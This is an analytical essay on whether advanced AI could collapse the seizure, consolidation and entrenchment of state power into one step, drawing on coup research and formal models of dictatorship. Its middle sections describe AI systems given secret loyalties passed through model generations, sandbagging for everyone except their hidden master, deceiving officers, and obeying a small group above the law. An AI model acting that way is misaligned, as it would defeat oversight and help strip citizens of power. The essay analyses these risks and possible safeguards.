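# Does advanced AI merge the seizure, consolidation and entrenchment of power into one step?

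## How power is seized, consolidated and entrenched

A group that takes over a state by force or fraud has to displace the people in office (seizure), bring the rest of the country under its orders (consolidation), and make itself impossible to remove (entrenchment). Many new rulers have seized power and then fallen while trying to consolidate it. Some researchers now argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could turn all three phases into a single event. Judging that argument requires knowing what has kept them separate so far.

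Most of the evidence comes from coups d'état. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite to unseat the sitting executive. This definition excludes revolutions, civil wars and foreign invasions, in which the main actors come from outside the state. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, enough to study as a group.

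### The three phases

In a seizure of power, a group displaces the existing holders of state power and gains obedience at the centre. Sharp and Jenkins write in *The Anti-Coup*, a manual on resisting coups, that the plotters usually move against the top members of the government and occupy ministries, military and police headquarters, and the control points for communications and transport. Successful coups, they write, are over within forty-eight hours. The seizure is complete when the old ministers have fled, resigned or gone to prison, the troops in the capital take orders from the new rulers, and nobody there obeys a rival.

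Consolidation is the period after a seizure in which the new rulers make the rest of the state and society obey, and remove those able to unseat them. According to Sharp and Jenkins, the plotters first use the part of the state they hold to gain control of the other parts, and can then use the state's combined power against the rest of society. Consolidation ends when the new rulers control the provinces, the ministries and the economy, and the likely challengers are gone. It can fail completely even after a smooth seizure. Zunes (2017) compared a dozen cases in *Civil Resistance Against Coups* and concluded that physical control of government buildings is different from political control of the state.

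Entrenchment is a condition in which no domestic or foreign actor has a realistic way to remove the rulers for the foreseeable future. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, similarly describes "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Long rule alone does not meet this standard. Idi Amin took Uganda in a coup in 1971 and held it for eight years, until Tanzanian troops drove him into exile. In Zambia, the United National Independence Party used violence and intimidation to secure its hold from 1967, banned its rivals, and still lost power in 1991. Both regimes had consolidated power but were not entrenched, since others were still able to remove them. Stead and Hobbs add that change has often come because a leader died or a society's values shifted, which even a ruler without rivals could not prevent.

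### Why a few soldiers can take a state

Coup plotters usually command only a small part of the army, yet the rest of the army often does not crush them, even though it has more guns. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh set out to explain why, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

One older explanation treats a coup as a battle, which the faster and more competent side wins. Another treats it as an election among officers, who back the side they agree with. The obvious difficulty with the battle view is that coups involve very little fighting. Edward Luttwak, the writer most associated with that view, himself remarks in the revised edition of his handbook *Coup d'État* (2016) that coups "rarely succeed if guns are much used". Singh's interviews are evidence against the election view. *The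 Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), a review of Singh's book by the historian Danny Orbach, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They considered their own interests and the safety of their men, and backed whoever seemed likely to win.

Singh therefore models a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such games as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". As an illustration, suppose an officer stands to lose 10 units (career, liberty, possibly life) if he ends up on the losing side, and values standing by the government for its own sake at 1 unit. If he thinks the plotters will win with probability *p*, his expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) if he joins them and 10*p* − 1 if he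 stays loyal. Joining becomes the better choice once *p* passes 0.55, so an officer who mildly prefers the government will desert it on slightly better than even odds. His estimate of *p* depends mostly on what he expects other officers to do, and theirs depends on what they expect of him. So the same army, with the same opinions, can settle on either side and stay there.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, gives an example of how a minority can win a coup. A tenth of the army storms the key buildings, intimidates the main commanders into silence and announces that the military supports the new leader. Most of the remaining soldiers may prefer the old leader, but they do not know this about each other, and asking is dangerous. Davidson also describes an easier method from Singh's book, in which the plotters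 call the top commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

Broadcasting matters for the same reason. Shortly after the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, Singh told the radio programme On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable". Plotters take the main stations, shut down the others and announce that they have already succeeded. The announcement is usually premature, but unit commanders who believe it act on it and so make it true. The Turkish plotters had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. Singh thinks a general who appeared on air himself would have been more convincing, because people assume that nobody takes that risk without expecting to win. On this account, bloodshed is a sign of weakness, because plotters shoot when they have failed to persuade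 others that the coup will succeed.

Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and raises others that fit the theory less well. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators kept assuring their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but this was no longer credible once it was known that Hitler had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, the senior generals were divided, and some of the undecided were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put the rebels down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's telephone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, makes a related objection about Ghana in 1967, where the plotters controlled the messages but loyal mid-level officers still arrested them.

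These cases limit the theory more than they overturn it. If the officer in the example valued loyalty at 8 units instead of 1, he would hold out until the plotters' chances passed 90 per cent. A coup needs more persuasion when loyalties are strong and the leader is alive and visible, but it still takes few people because so many others stand aside.

### Why the same soldiers cannot run it

A coup can happen if people merely stand aside, but running a country requires their active cooperation. Soldiers have to hold the provinces, officials have to collect taxes and pass on orders, and workers have to keep the power stations running. According to Zunes, new rulers need the state's own civilian and security staff to keep the government working. They also need local governments, independent institutions and the general population to accept their authority.

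People who seize power seldom start with much control over the state. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, call those who oust the incumbent, together with their organised supporters, the "seizure group". They note that this group often does not take over the bureaucracy, courts and police, which are still staffed at least partly by people the previous rulers hired. An officer corps can count on discipline among soldiers but not among civilians. Plotters may also lack a plan for governing. After the coups in Sudan in 1958 and Iraq in 1968, the new governments had little idea how to administer the country, and the organisers of the efficient Mauritanian coup of 2008 had apparently not thought through who would sit on the ruling council. This is partly why, as Sharp and Jenkins observe, usurpers normally try to keep the civil service, the police and local government intact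 and put them under new command.

The Kapp Putsch of March 1920 is the standard example of what happens when that fails. Right-wing soldiers and veterans occupied Berlin, and nearly all of the German military either supported them or stayed neutral. Up to 12 million workers then went on strike, according to Zunes. Gas, water and electricity failed in the capital, the banks refused to give the new rulers money, and the rulers could not find secretaries to type their memos, so the coup collapsed. Refusal can also come more slowly. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

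A ruler's coalition consists of the people whose active support the ruler needs to stay in power. It is much smaller than the population and normally larger than the group that carried out the seizure, and recruiting it is a large part of consolidation. Its armed members pose a particular problem because, Geddes and colleagues argue, weapons and men are spread among many officers, and these officers can credibly threaten to oust a dictator who does not consult them. A counter-coup is an attempt, usually by insiders, to oust rulers who have recently taken power themselves. In June 1979 Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings and other young Ghanaian officers overthrew General Fred Akuffo, who had himself displaced another general less than a year earlier.

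New rulers therefore want to remove anyone strong enough to unseat them, but they often need those same people's help to govern. A dictator can consult and share power with officers who pose such a threat, but Geddes and colleagues point out that this bargain is only worth making if the officers can promise support in return. Officers in a divided or undisciplined army can't make that promise, because their juniors may launch a coup without them. Purges, promotions and bargains over posts take time, and rulers remain vulnerable in the meantime.

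### Executive coups

An executive coup, also called a self-coup or *autogolpe*, is led by a sitting head of government rather than by soldiers. The leader removes the checks on their own power. Sometimes this happens all at once, as when a president falsely claims an emergency and suspends the constitution. More often it is gradual. Davidson describes leaders who fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and change the law to move authority into their own office, until the old legal order is gone, at a point that is hard to date.

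His main example is Venezuela, which was a working democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Geddes and colleagues place the decisive change between 2002 and 2005, when the elected government of Hugo Chávez harassed the opposition, arrested its leaders and interfered with the media. The process did not go smoothly, and at one point opponents detained Chávez before he returned to office.

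In an executive coup, much of the consolidation often comes before the seizure. A general who storms the palace has to win over the ministries afterwards, but an elected president already commands them lawfully, and has often spent years replacing judges, officials and commanders before the break becomes visible. A president who dismisses parliament still needs soldiers who will help or at least stay in barracks. When the Senegalese prime minister Mamadou Dia tried to take power from inside the government in 1962, he failed, according to Powell and Thyne, because he could not win support throughout the military. Davidson reads the record as showing that mature democracies have been quite robust against military coups but noticeably less so, in recent years, against executive ones.

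### Where one phase ends and the next begins

Scholars disagree on these boundaries. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". They therefore class the Soviet coup of August 1991, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, as a failure. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2019) requires a month of effective authority. A coup whose leaders fell on the tenth day would be a success in the first dataset and a failure in the second. The political scientist Rosemary O'Kane set no minimum duration and asked whether the conspirators had installed a government of their own choosing. Powell and Thyne rejected this test because some plotters do not want to govern. Those in Mauritania in 2005, for example, held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

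Scholars disagree about whether executive coups count as coups. Sharp and Jenkins include them. Powell and Thyne exclude them because the executive is the perpetrator, not the target, and Marshall and Marshall record them under a separate heading. Singh included a 1975 self-coup in Ghana among his cases, but Rabinowitz objected that it was a purge of the kind nearly all autocrats carry out. Such a purge could belong to either the seizure or the consolidation of power, depending on which event one treats as the start.

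The phases can also overlap without AI. In Turkey in 1980, the high command planned the coup together, put it to a vote among the generals, and then ruled through a council of the service chiefs. The whole army joined the coup, so there was little left to consolidate within it. If a single regiment had carried out the same coup, it would have had to win over all those commanders afterwards. Consolidation is shorter when new rulers already have the support of the people they need on the first day. Entrenchment did not follow in Turkey, however, and the officers later supervised a return to civilian rule.

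Consolidation could in principle also be short because the rulers need hardly anyone. Davidson suggests that sufficiently powerful AI might have replaced the parts of Ghanaian society that stopped cooperating with the junta. Stead and Hobbs raise the possibility that AI could also replace the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials on whom heads of state have always relied. The single-step claim is based on this idea. A group whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, and would obey only that group, would need nobody else's cooperation to take or run a state. It would therefore pass from seizure to entrenchment without a separate consolidation phase.

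## The argument that AI makes it one step

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a few people could use AI to take over a country. It considers AI far more capable than any that existed when it was written. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, public administration and hacking, and it could control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power in which AI does work that would otherwise need many people.

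### The premises

Put in order, their argument runs as follows.

1. Rulers, dictators included, have always depended on many other people: soldiers who supply force, officials who carry out orders, and workers who keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse.
2. AI will become able to do all of this work.
3. A small group could make such AI obey it, openly or in secret, in place of the law.
4. With a loyal automated force, the group could seize the state without persuading human soldiers, and a fraction of the country's forces might be enough.
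5. If officials and workers then refused to cooperate, AI could replace them, so strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing.
6. AI could also replace the people who had supported the coup, so nobody inside the state could unseat the new rulers.

They conclude that the new rulers would have "an unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power", which they might keep indefinitely.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over society without any takeover, makes the same point about states in general and adds that governments also rely on their citizens for taxes. It compares an automated state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens because they do not need their taxes. The comparison only partly supports premise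 5, because the rulers of such countries still spend some of the oil money on keeping elites and the army loyal.

For premise 2, Davidson and colleagues offer a rough calculation. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per second. If AI by then got as much out of each calculation as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers, day and night. That would be plenty to staff any civil service. But soldiers and electricians need bodies as well as brains, so for them premise 2 also depends on building robots.

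*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, supports premise 6. They write that a dictator would no longer need a coalition if AI that followed the dictator's commands performed the key functions of the state. Their main example is a ruler already in office who builds an automated army and police force, so a ruler could stop depending on a coalition without a coup. Political scientists' formal models of what rulers do when they need fewer supporters also bear directly on premise 6.

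### How a few people could come to control such AI

Premise 3 carries much of the weight, and Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors that could make it true.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group above law and institutions. A head of state could argue for this on the ordinary grounds that the armed forces take orders from the top and a machine should not second-guess its commander. The alternative is hard to specify, because an AI system that follows the law still has to decide what to do when a court and a president disagree about what the law is. In a war or an emergency, governments might deploy systems in a hurry, before settling this question. A singularly loyal system would follow illegal orders without the reluctance that human soldiers and officials have often shown.

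A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than the person or organisation it appears to serve. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to create one. This person would replace the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until the company's AI was designing or running weapons for the army. In 2025 they thought it would still be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Davidson told AXRP that some obstacles might persist, since someone could invent a better test years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. The loyalty would also have to survive in hundreds of specialised weapon systems, whose designs the military's own reviewers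 might inspect.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI. Rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, or a government decision to merge competing projects could leave one project far ahead of the rest. Executives or senior officials in that project could reserve the strongest systems for themselves on security grounds. Automation would also remove the employees who now share that access and might object.

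The risk factors also reinforce each other. A head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether those already there were loyal enough to support a coup. A company head could use openly loyal systems to build secretly loyal ones. Secretly loyal systems could then do deliberately poor work for everyone except their real master, who would in effect have exclusive access to their full abilities.

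Secrecy, exclusive access and loyalty change in importance after the seizure. Secrecy protects plotters from discovery, so rulers who have already won need it much less. Exclusive access to AI still matters, because opponents with equally good AI could fight back at any time. But premises 5 and 6 depend mainly on loyalty, because the replacements for officials are useful to a new ruler only if they obey.

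### What the single-step claim adds

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could make power easier to seize and the resulting rule much harder to end, but they do not argue that both would happen at the same moment. In their account, a coup leader may start with some human supporters, and automation could "subsequently" make it possible to discard them. Until then, those supporters could attempt a counter-coup, like any other coalition.

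Davidson and colleagues also see limits to what a coup in one country would achieve. Leaders who dominated the whole world could make their control permanent, but if they held only one state, outside powers could prevent this unless they had agreed by treaty not to interfere. Davidson and colleagues think a coup in the leading AI country, which they took in 2025 to be the United States, could "ultimately" give its leaders control over everyone else, but this too would come after the coup.

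MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise discuss the concentration of power and the lock-in of values as separate problems. They list a loyal automated army under both, because it helps a leader gain power and then keep it. Under lock-in they add other developments that a group with such an army might not have, including mass surveillance, reliable lie detection, and the ability to store a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing the workforce with fresh copies of it.

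So the single-step claim needs two more premises.

7. AI replacements for soldiers, officials, workers and supporters are all ready when the group seizes power.
8. By that time no foreign state or other outsider can remove the group either.

Premises 1 to 6 could all be true even if 7 and 8 were false. AI would then change how each phase went, perhaps drastically, but a new ruler would still have to get through a period of weakness.

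### Speed, sufficiency and independence

People who say that AI merges the phases can mean quite different things by it.

Proponents may mean that the phases still occur but pass too quickly for anyone to resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people and institutions still think and act at their usual pace. At ten times the historical speed, they calculate, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A group with the best AI might gain control of the ministries and provinces while its opponents were still working out what had happened. Whether it could depends on how much time the new rulers need compared with their opponents. Cyberattacks and orders to existing machines could take hours, but building new machines takes longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated industry could double its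 output every few years or even months. Months would be very fast for an economy, but a new ruler can lose power in that time, as General Akuffo of Ghana did after less than a year. Opponents might also have AI of their own, which would speed them up too.

Another claim is that the means of seizing power are also enough to consolidate and entrench it. An infantry regiment can capture a finance ministry but cannot run one, whereas a general-purpose AI system that planned the attack might also be able to administer the tax system, and its owners could copy it as often as their computers allowed. This is the most distinctive part of the case for AI, because earlier weapons gave plotters more force but no more administrators. Assessing it requires evidence of how many kinds of work the same systems can do, and how much of that work they already do. The claim is more plausible for office work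 than for manual work. Davidson told AXRP that the picture of robot soldiers replacing human ones one for one is a simplification, and that he instead expects many different AI systems to control many different kinds of equipment. Armed drones of that sort could guard a power station without being able to repair it.

The phases could also merge because the ruler no longer has to bargain with anyone. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon needs a great many willing people, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". She expects AI to remove that limit. Theories of dictatorship and studies of whether AI systems stay obedient both bear on this claim about leverage. So does the question of who would still have something the ruler needed, such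 as the foreign firms that make advanced chips.

A ruler who does not depend on other people may still take control slowly. With a small robot army, a ruler might not need to bargain with anybody at home but still take years to subdue a large country by force. It is also possible to move quickly while depending on others, as the Kapp plotters did when they occupied Berlin and then found that they needed the cooperation of nearly everyone.

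### Three thresholds

If seizure, consolidation and entrenchment each have their own threshold, it is easier to check whether they would all happen at once if AI could do all these jobs.

- For seizure, the group needs control of enough armed force to take the centre without anyone stopping it.
- For consolidation, it needs substitutes for the officials and workers who might refuse to serve it. (It could also win those people over in the usual way, but then the phase is still there.)
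- For entrenchment, it needs all of this and safety from outsiders as well.

The last requirement is easy to overlook because premises 1 to 6 are almost entirely about people inside the country. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list foreign intervention as a past source of instability, separate from the ageing and death of leaders and from changes that favour new values. Hadshar gives the examples of Nazi Germany, which other countries conquered, and the Soviet Union, which lost a long competition with rivals that ran things differently. More obedient officials would not have prevented the Allied armies from defeating Hitler.

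Let *F*, *W* and *X* be the dates on which the group's AI passes the thresholds for force, for officials and workers, and for outsiders, and let *S* be the date of the seizure. A group that relies on AI alone cannot seize power before *F*. If it seizes power before *W*, it depends on human officials and workers until *W*. It becomes entrenched at *W* or *X*, whichever is later. The phases merge only if *W* and *X* both fall on or before *S*.

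Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is 2032, *W* is 2035 and *X* is 2040. A group that stages its coup at the first opportunity, in 2032, depends on human officials and workers for three years and is exposed to foreign powers for eight. If the same group waits until 2040, it seizes, consolidates and entrenches power in one step. AI progress is the same in both cases, and only the date of the coup differs.

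A sensible group might not wait, because an auditor could discover the secret loyalty, an election could remove the plotters from office, or a rival could move first. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that many of the people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to get an easy chance. Such people would probably move soon after *F*. If so, the earliest AI-enabled coups would be the least likely to happen in a single step.

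The thresholds need not come in this order. Officials work mainly with documents, so AI could replace many of them before it could replace infantry. Manual workers are probably harder to replace than either, and a state that had automated its ministries but not its ports would still be vulnerable to a dock strike.

### A loyal tenth of the army

Davidson's example shows how far apart the thresholds can be. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, suggested that a coup would be hard to start if military AI systems were as diverse as people. Davidson replied that it could be enough for 10 per cent of the systems to be loyal, though more would be better. In his example, the other 90 per cent are designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, so they would not block the loyal systems and the coup would succeed.

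This removes the guessing from Singh's coordination game. The machines stand aside because their designers decided in advance that they should. Plotters could know before they started how most of the army would behave, so they would not need to seize a radio station or bluff any generals.

The example depends heavily on the 90 per cent staying passive. If one in nine of those systems had orders to defend the constitution, the defenders would match the plotters' systems in number. How many systems obey the plotters, relative to how many resist them, matters much more than the plotters' share of the whole army. This is a problem for one safeguard that Davidson and colleagues propose, which is to buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single supplier could enable a coup. If the other suppliers' systems do nothing in a crisis, a supplier with a tenth of the market could enable one.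 Davidson suggested on AXRP putting two companies' systems in the same robot, one to control it and the other able to shut it down, which would deal with this better.

Suppose the plotters in Davidson's example win, and hold the capital with a tenth of the automated forces while the rest are idle. Somebody now has to command the idle machines, and whether they obey the plotters depends on how their designers programmed them to recognise a lawful commander. In the meantime, the tenth they control has to hold the provinces. It cannot collect taxes or keep the electricity on, and the example doesn't include AI that can. Kapp was in a very similar position in Berlin in 1920. Davidson's example therefore meets the threshold for seizure, but not for consolidation or entrenchment.

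Davidson and colleagues describe several other routes to a coup. The table compares them by what the group would have when it seized power.

| Route to power | Enough force at the centre | Substitutes for officials and workers | Safety from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of military AI is secretly loyal | Yes, if the rest stay passive | No | No |
| Plotters hack the army's AI systems | Yes, while their access lasts | No | Worse than before, if they have disabled part of the army |
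| An AI adviser tells officers that the coup has already won | Yes, if they believe it | No | Unchanged |
| A company secretly builds its own robot force | Yes, if nobody finds out in time | Partly: it has automated its own workforce but not the state's | Only with a very large technological lead |
| A head of government automates the state first | Yes | Yes, if automation is complete | Only if the country already dominates the others |

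The route through an AI adviser is the most traditional of these. The plotters control a system that many officers rely on, and have every copy recommend support for the coup at the same time. This could work very well for taking power, but every officer and official would still be in place afterward, and some of them would soon learn that they had been deceived.

Companies come closer to passing several thresholds at once. A firm that had replaced its own employees and built many factories and robots would have solved part of the labour problem before it made any weapons. It would still have to run courts, hospitals and a currency, though it might be able to adapt its systems to that work fairly quickly.

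### When the seizure comes last

The last row of the table is the strongest case for the single-step claim, and it reverses the usual order. Davidson described on the AXRP podcast how it might happen in the United States. Tension with China rises, and the government hurries to put AI into the armed forces. The president insists that military AI should follow the commander-in-chief, as the military's existing drones do. Critics object that this would make a coup possible, but the president has loyal supporters and a record of punishing opponents, and gets the policy through. The president needs neither secrecy nor unusually good AI advice, because the strategy is obvious and the legal argument for it is at least respectable.

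After that, Davidson expects it to become clear gradually, without any dramatic moment, that nobody can stop the president. The president ignores one check on executive power and then another, and uses drones to send protesters home. AI takes over the work of officials who disobey, and anyone who openly refuses loses their job or goes to prison. Davidson thinks the president would avoid using more force than necessary, because it would still help if people saw the government as legitimate.

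Much of this automation could happen without a plotter. According to Kulveit and colleagues, an ordinary government would want it because AI administration promises to be cheaper and faster, rival states will be adopting it, and machines under effective control do not take bribes or build their own power bases. A government could automate its police, tax offices and army for these reasons, then leave them to a successor with different aims. Hadshar thinks the final break might never come. Elections could continue while a small group made the important decisions, because the public would have lost the means to pressure it.

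If automation is complete by the time a leader dissolves the legislature, the domestic part of premise 7 is true. Hardly any officials remain to obstruct the new order, and workers can strike, but the strike has no effect. On that day, seizure and consolidation would look like a single event.

But consolidation would already have been under way, possibly for years. In the terms used above, *S* comes after *W* because the leader spent the intervening time in office building the substitutes. Opponents therefore do have time to resist, but it comes before the seizure. This period is more favourable to them in some respects, since courts, legislatures and human officers still have power and much of the process is public. It is also harder to use, because each step has a plausible justification and there is no single day when soldiers have to choose a side or unions have a reason to call a general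 strike. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia are already perhaps halfway through this process or further, because their leaders begin with so few checks on them.

Even if the order were reversed, a president who no longer needed any citizen's help would still face other governments with armies and possibly with AI as good as the president's own. Davidson thinks that the ruler of a weaker country might secure permanent power by striking a deal with a stronger one such as the United States. That ruler would still have to bargain with a foreign government, even without needing generals, officials or workers at home.

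## What models of dictatorship predict when supporters are not needed

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to free rulers from depending on supporters, leaving nobody inside the state able to unseat them. Political scientists have for decades used mathematical models to study how dictators and their supporters bargain when no court can enforce their promises. These models were not built to study AI, but each has a term for how much a ruler depends on others, so one can lower that term towards zero and see what the model predicts.

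### A shrinking winning coalition

Selectorate theory comes from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors. The selectorate is everyone who could become a supporter of the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the current leader needs to stay in office. In this section, *S* is the number of people in the selectorate and *W* is the number in the winning coalition, not the dates used earlier. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) puts *W*/*S* at about a half in a democracy and close to zero in a personal autocracy.

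They also give a one-period version of the theory. The leader has revenue *R* and offers every member of the coalition the same reward. A challenger also needs *W* backers, at least one of whom has to desert the leader. The challenger can promise each backer at most *R*/*W*, which would use up the whole revenue. But once in office, the challenger will pick the *W* people he or she likes best from the entire selectorate, so a deserter has only a *W*/*S* chance of keeping a place. The promise is therefore worth *R*/*W* × *W*/*S* = *R*/*S* to a deserter. A leader who pays each member *R*/*S* loses nobody and keeps *R*(1 − *W*/*S*).

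The table shows what happens with a revenue of 1,000 units and a selectorate of 1,000 people as the coalition shrinks.

| Size of coalition (*W*) | Challenger's best offer to each backer | Deserter's chance of keeping a place | Leader's payment to each member | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 500 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 900 |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 990 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 999 |

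In this model, a leader who needs fewer supporters pays the same price for each one and so spends less in total. A leader with ten supporters is as safe as one with 500 and almost twice as rich. Gehlbach and colleagues use this result to explain why personal dictators can rob and repress even their own inner circle and stay in power.

At *W* = 0 the formula gives the leader all 1,000 units, but the reasoning behind it no longer applies. The leader was safe because supporters feared losing their places, and now there are no supporters. A challenger needs as many backers as the leader does, which is now none, and the model does not determine which of them would win.

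Shrinking the coalition also creates a problem for the leader. The model assumes that coalition members are certain to keep their places, but officials who can see AI taking over their colleagues' work probably don't feel that certainty. If they think they have only a 50 per cent chance of staying, a leader with a coalition of 100 has to promise each of them 2 units instead of 1. If they think their chance is 10 per cent, the same as under a challenger, the leader has to promise each of them 10 units, which takes the whole revenue.

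Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, finds the same effect in a multi-period version of the model. In an example with a selectorate of 10,000 and a coalition of 300, the leader keeps about 20,780 units if insiders feel secure, and nothing if they are as unsure of the leader as of the challenger. Zeilberger notes that such a change can come quickly. In early 2011, after Hosni Mubarak had ruled Egypt for three decades, his supporters took less than a month to stop believing they were safer with him than without him.

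Selectorate theory predicts that rulers are safe with a small coalition of supporters but may be in danger while they are making it smaller. A ruler who is automating the state might avoid this danger if insiders expected every possible successor to automate it too, because they would then gain little by deserting.

### Roff's argument about autonomous weapons

In March 2016, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, the researcher Heather Roff applied selectorate theory to autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Most of the debate about these weapons concerned war between states, but Roff was more interested in what dictators might do with them at home.

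She expected autonomous weapons to spread even to states that could not build them, through open sales or a black market. A dictator who linked the weapons to systems that track people's faces, movements and online activity could find and attack opponents without a large police force or militia, and would not have to reward the weapons with money or status. The weapons could also frighten members of the winning coalition into supporting the dictator, who would then have less need to pay them. In the table above, these changes would reduce both the number of members and the 1 unit each one costs.

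Roff answers two objections. The first is that leaders need large bureaucracies, whose members want something in return for their support. She accepts this, but replies that every system of terror so far has depended on human enforcers, who are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle". Her reply works better for police than for other officials, because an armed drone could force a tax inspector to come to work but could not inspect accounts. The second objection is that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. Roff thinks they might not, if the ruler has enough technology and an income from natural resources or foreign aid.

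A reader replied to Roff with a version that needs much less advanced technology. If riot-control robots still required human operators, a ruler could put the operators in a few buildings, record everything they did, and have a small number of armed loyalists watch them. The operators would be unarmed and far from the crowd. *W* would fall from the size of a police force to the number of armed loyalists, who would then be in a strong position to make demands.

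Surveillance alone does less to reduce *W*. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats who use AI to watch their citizens still rely on henchmen to act on what it finds, and that these henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey.

### How a ruler outgrows the allies

Selectorate theory takes the size of the coalition as given. Svolik's 2009 paper *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who tries to change the balance of power with the ruling coalition. The dictator shares power with the coalition but can use the office to take more than the agreed share, and the coalition can deter this only by threatening a coup. Because a coup is dangerous and members cannot see everything the dictator does, they tolerate encroachments that are small or uncertain. Each successful encroachment makes the dictator stronger and a later coup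 less likely to work. Svolik calls the regime a contested dictatorship while the coalition can credibly threaten a coup, and an established dictatorship once the dictator is too strong for the threat to be credible.

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik compare the share of a country's power that the ruler controls (λ) with the share needed to stay in office (κ). The ruler can govern alone if λ is greater than κ, but needs allies to supply the difference if λ is smaller.

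Suppose κ is 0.6 and the ruler's share, λ, starts at 0.3. Everyone else together has 0.7, which is enough to govern without the ruler. If the ruler takes another 0.05 each year, λ reaches 0.4 after two years. Beyond that point the others have less than 0.6, so they could still bring down the government by leaving it, but they could not form their own. After six years λ reaches 0.6, and any further gain lets the ruler govern without allies. The allies' best chance to replace the ruler is therefore in the first two years, when the ruler's gains are smallest and give them the least reason for alarm.

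Allies may fail to act even if they are alarmed, because a rebellion succeeds only if enough of them join. Boix and Svolik's model resembles Singh's coordination game between officers, but adds a bribe. A loyal ally receives *b* if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. A rebel receives whatever the challenger offers, minus a punishment *r* if the rebellion fails. Allies have to discuss alternatives in secret, so each hears of the offer separately and judges it a little differently. An undecided ally can't tell how many others will join, so should rebel only if the offer is worth more than *t*(*b* + *r*), where *t* is the share of allies needed for a successful rebellion.

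If *b* is 1, *r* is 5 and *t* is a half, the challenger has to offer more than 3, or three times what the ruler pays. If the ruler cheats the allies by paying them nothing, the challenger still has to offer more than 2.5, so fear of punishment does much more than payment to keep the allies loyal. If AI strengthened the ruler so much that the challenger needed nine-tenths of the allies to win, the challenger would have to offer more than 5.4 to allies who were still being paid.

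Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party. Boix and Svolik think such bodies help because regular meetings let allies check whether the ruler is keeping the bargain, which also benefits the ruler by making mistaken rebellions less likely. But this works only while the allies are able to rebel. They predict that rulers will abandon these institutions when the balance of power shifts sharply in their favour. A politburo would therefore probably not protect its members from a ruler whose AI had taken λ past κ.

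### Whether AI lets a ruler start above the threshold

In Svolik's theory, dictators become established by surviving a contested period. The single-step claim, in these terms, is that AI would let a new ruler begin with λ already above κ. This is possible in principle, since the mathematics doesn't require power to come from people. But AI would have to give the ruler enough power to govern the whole country, not only to capture the capital.

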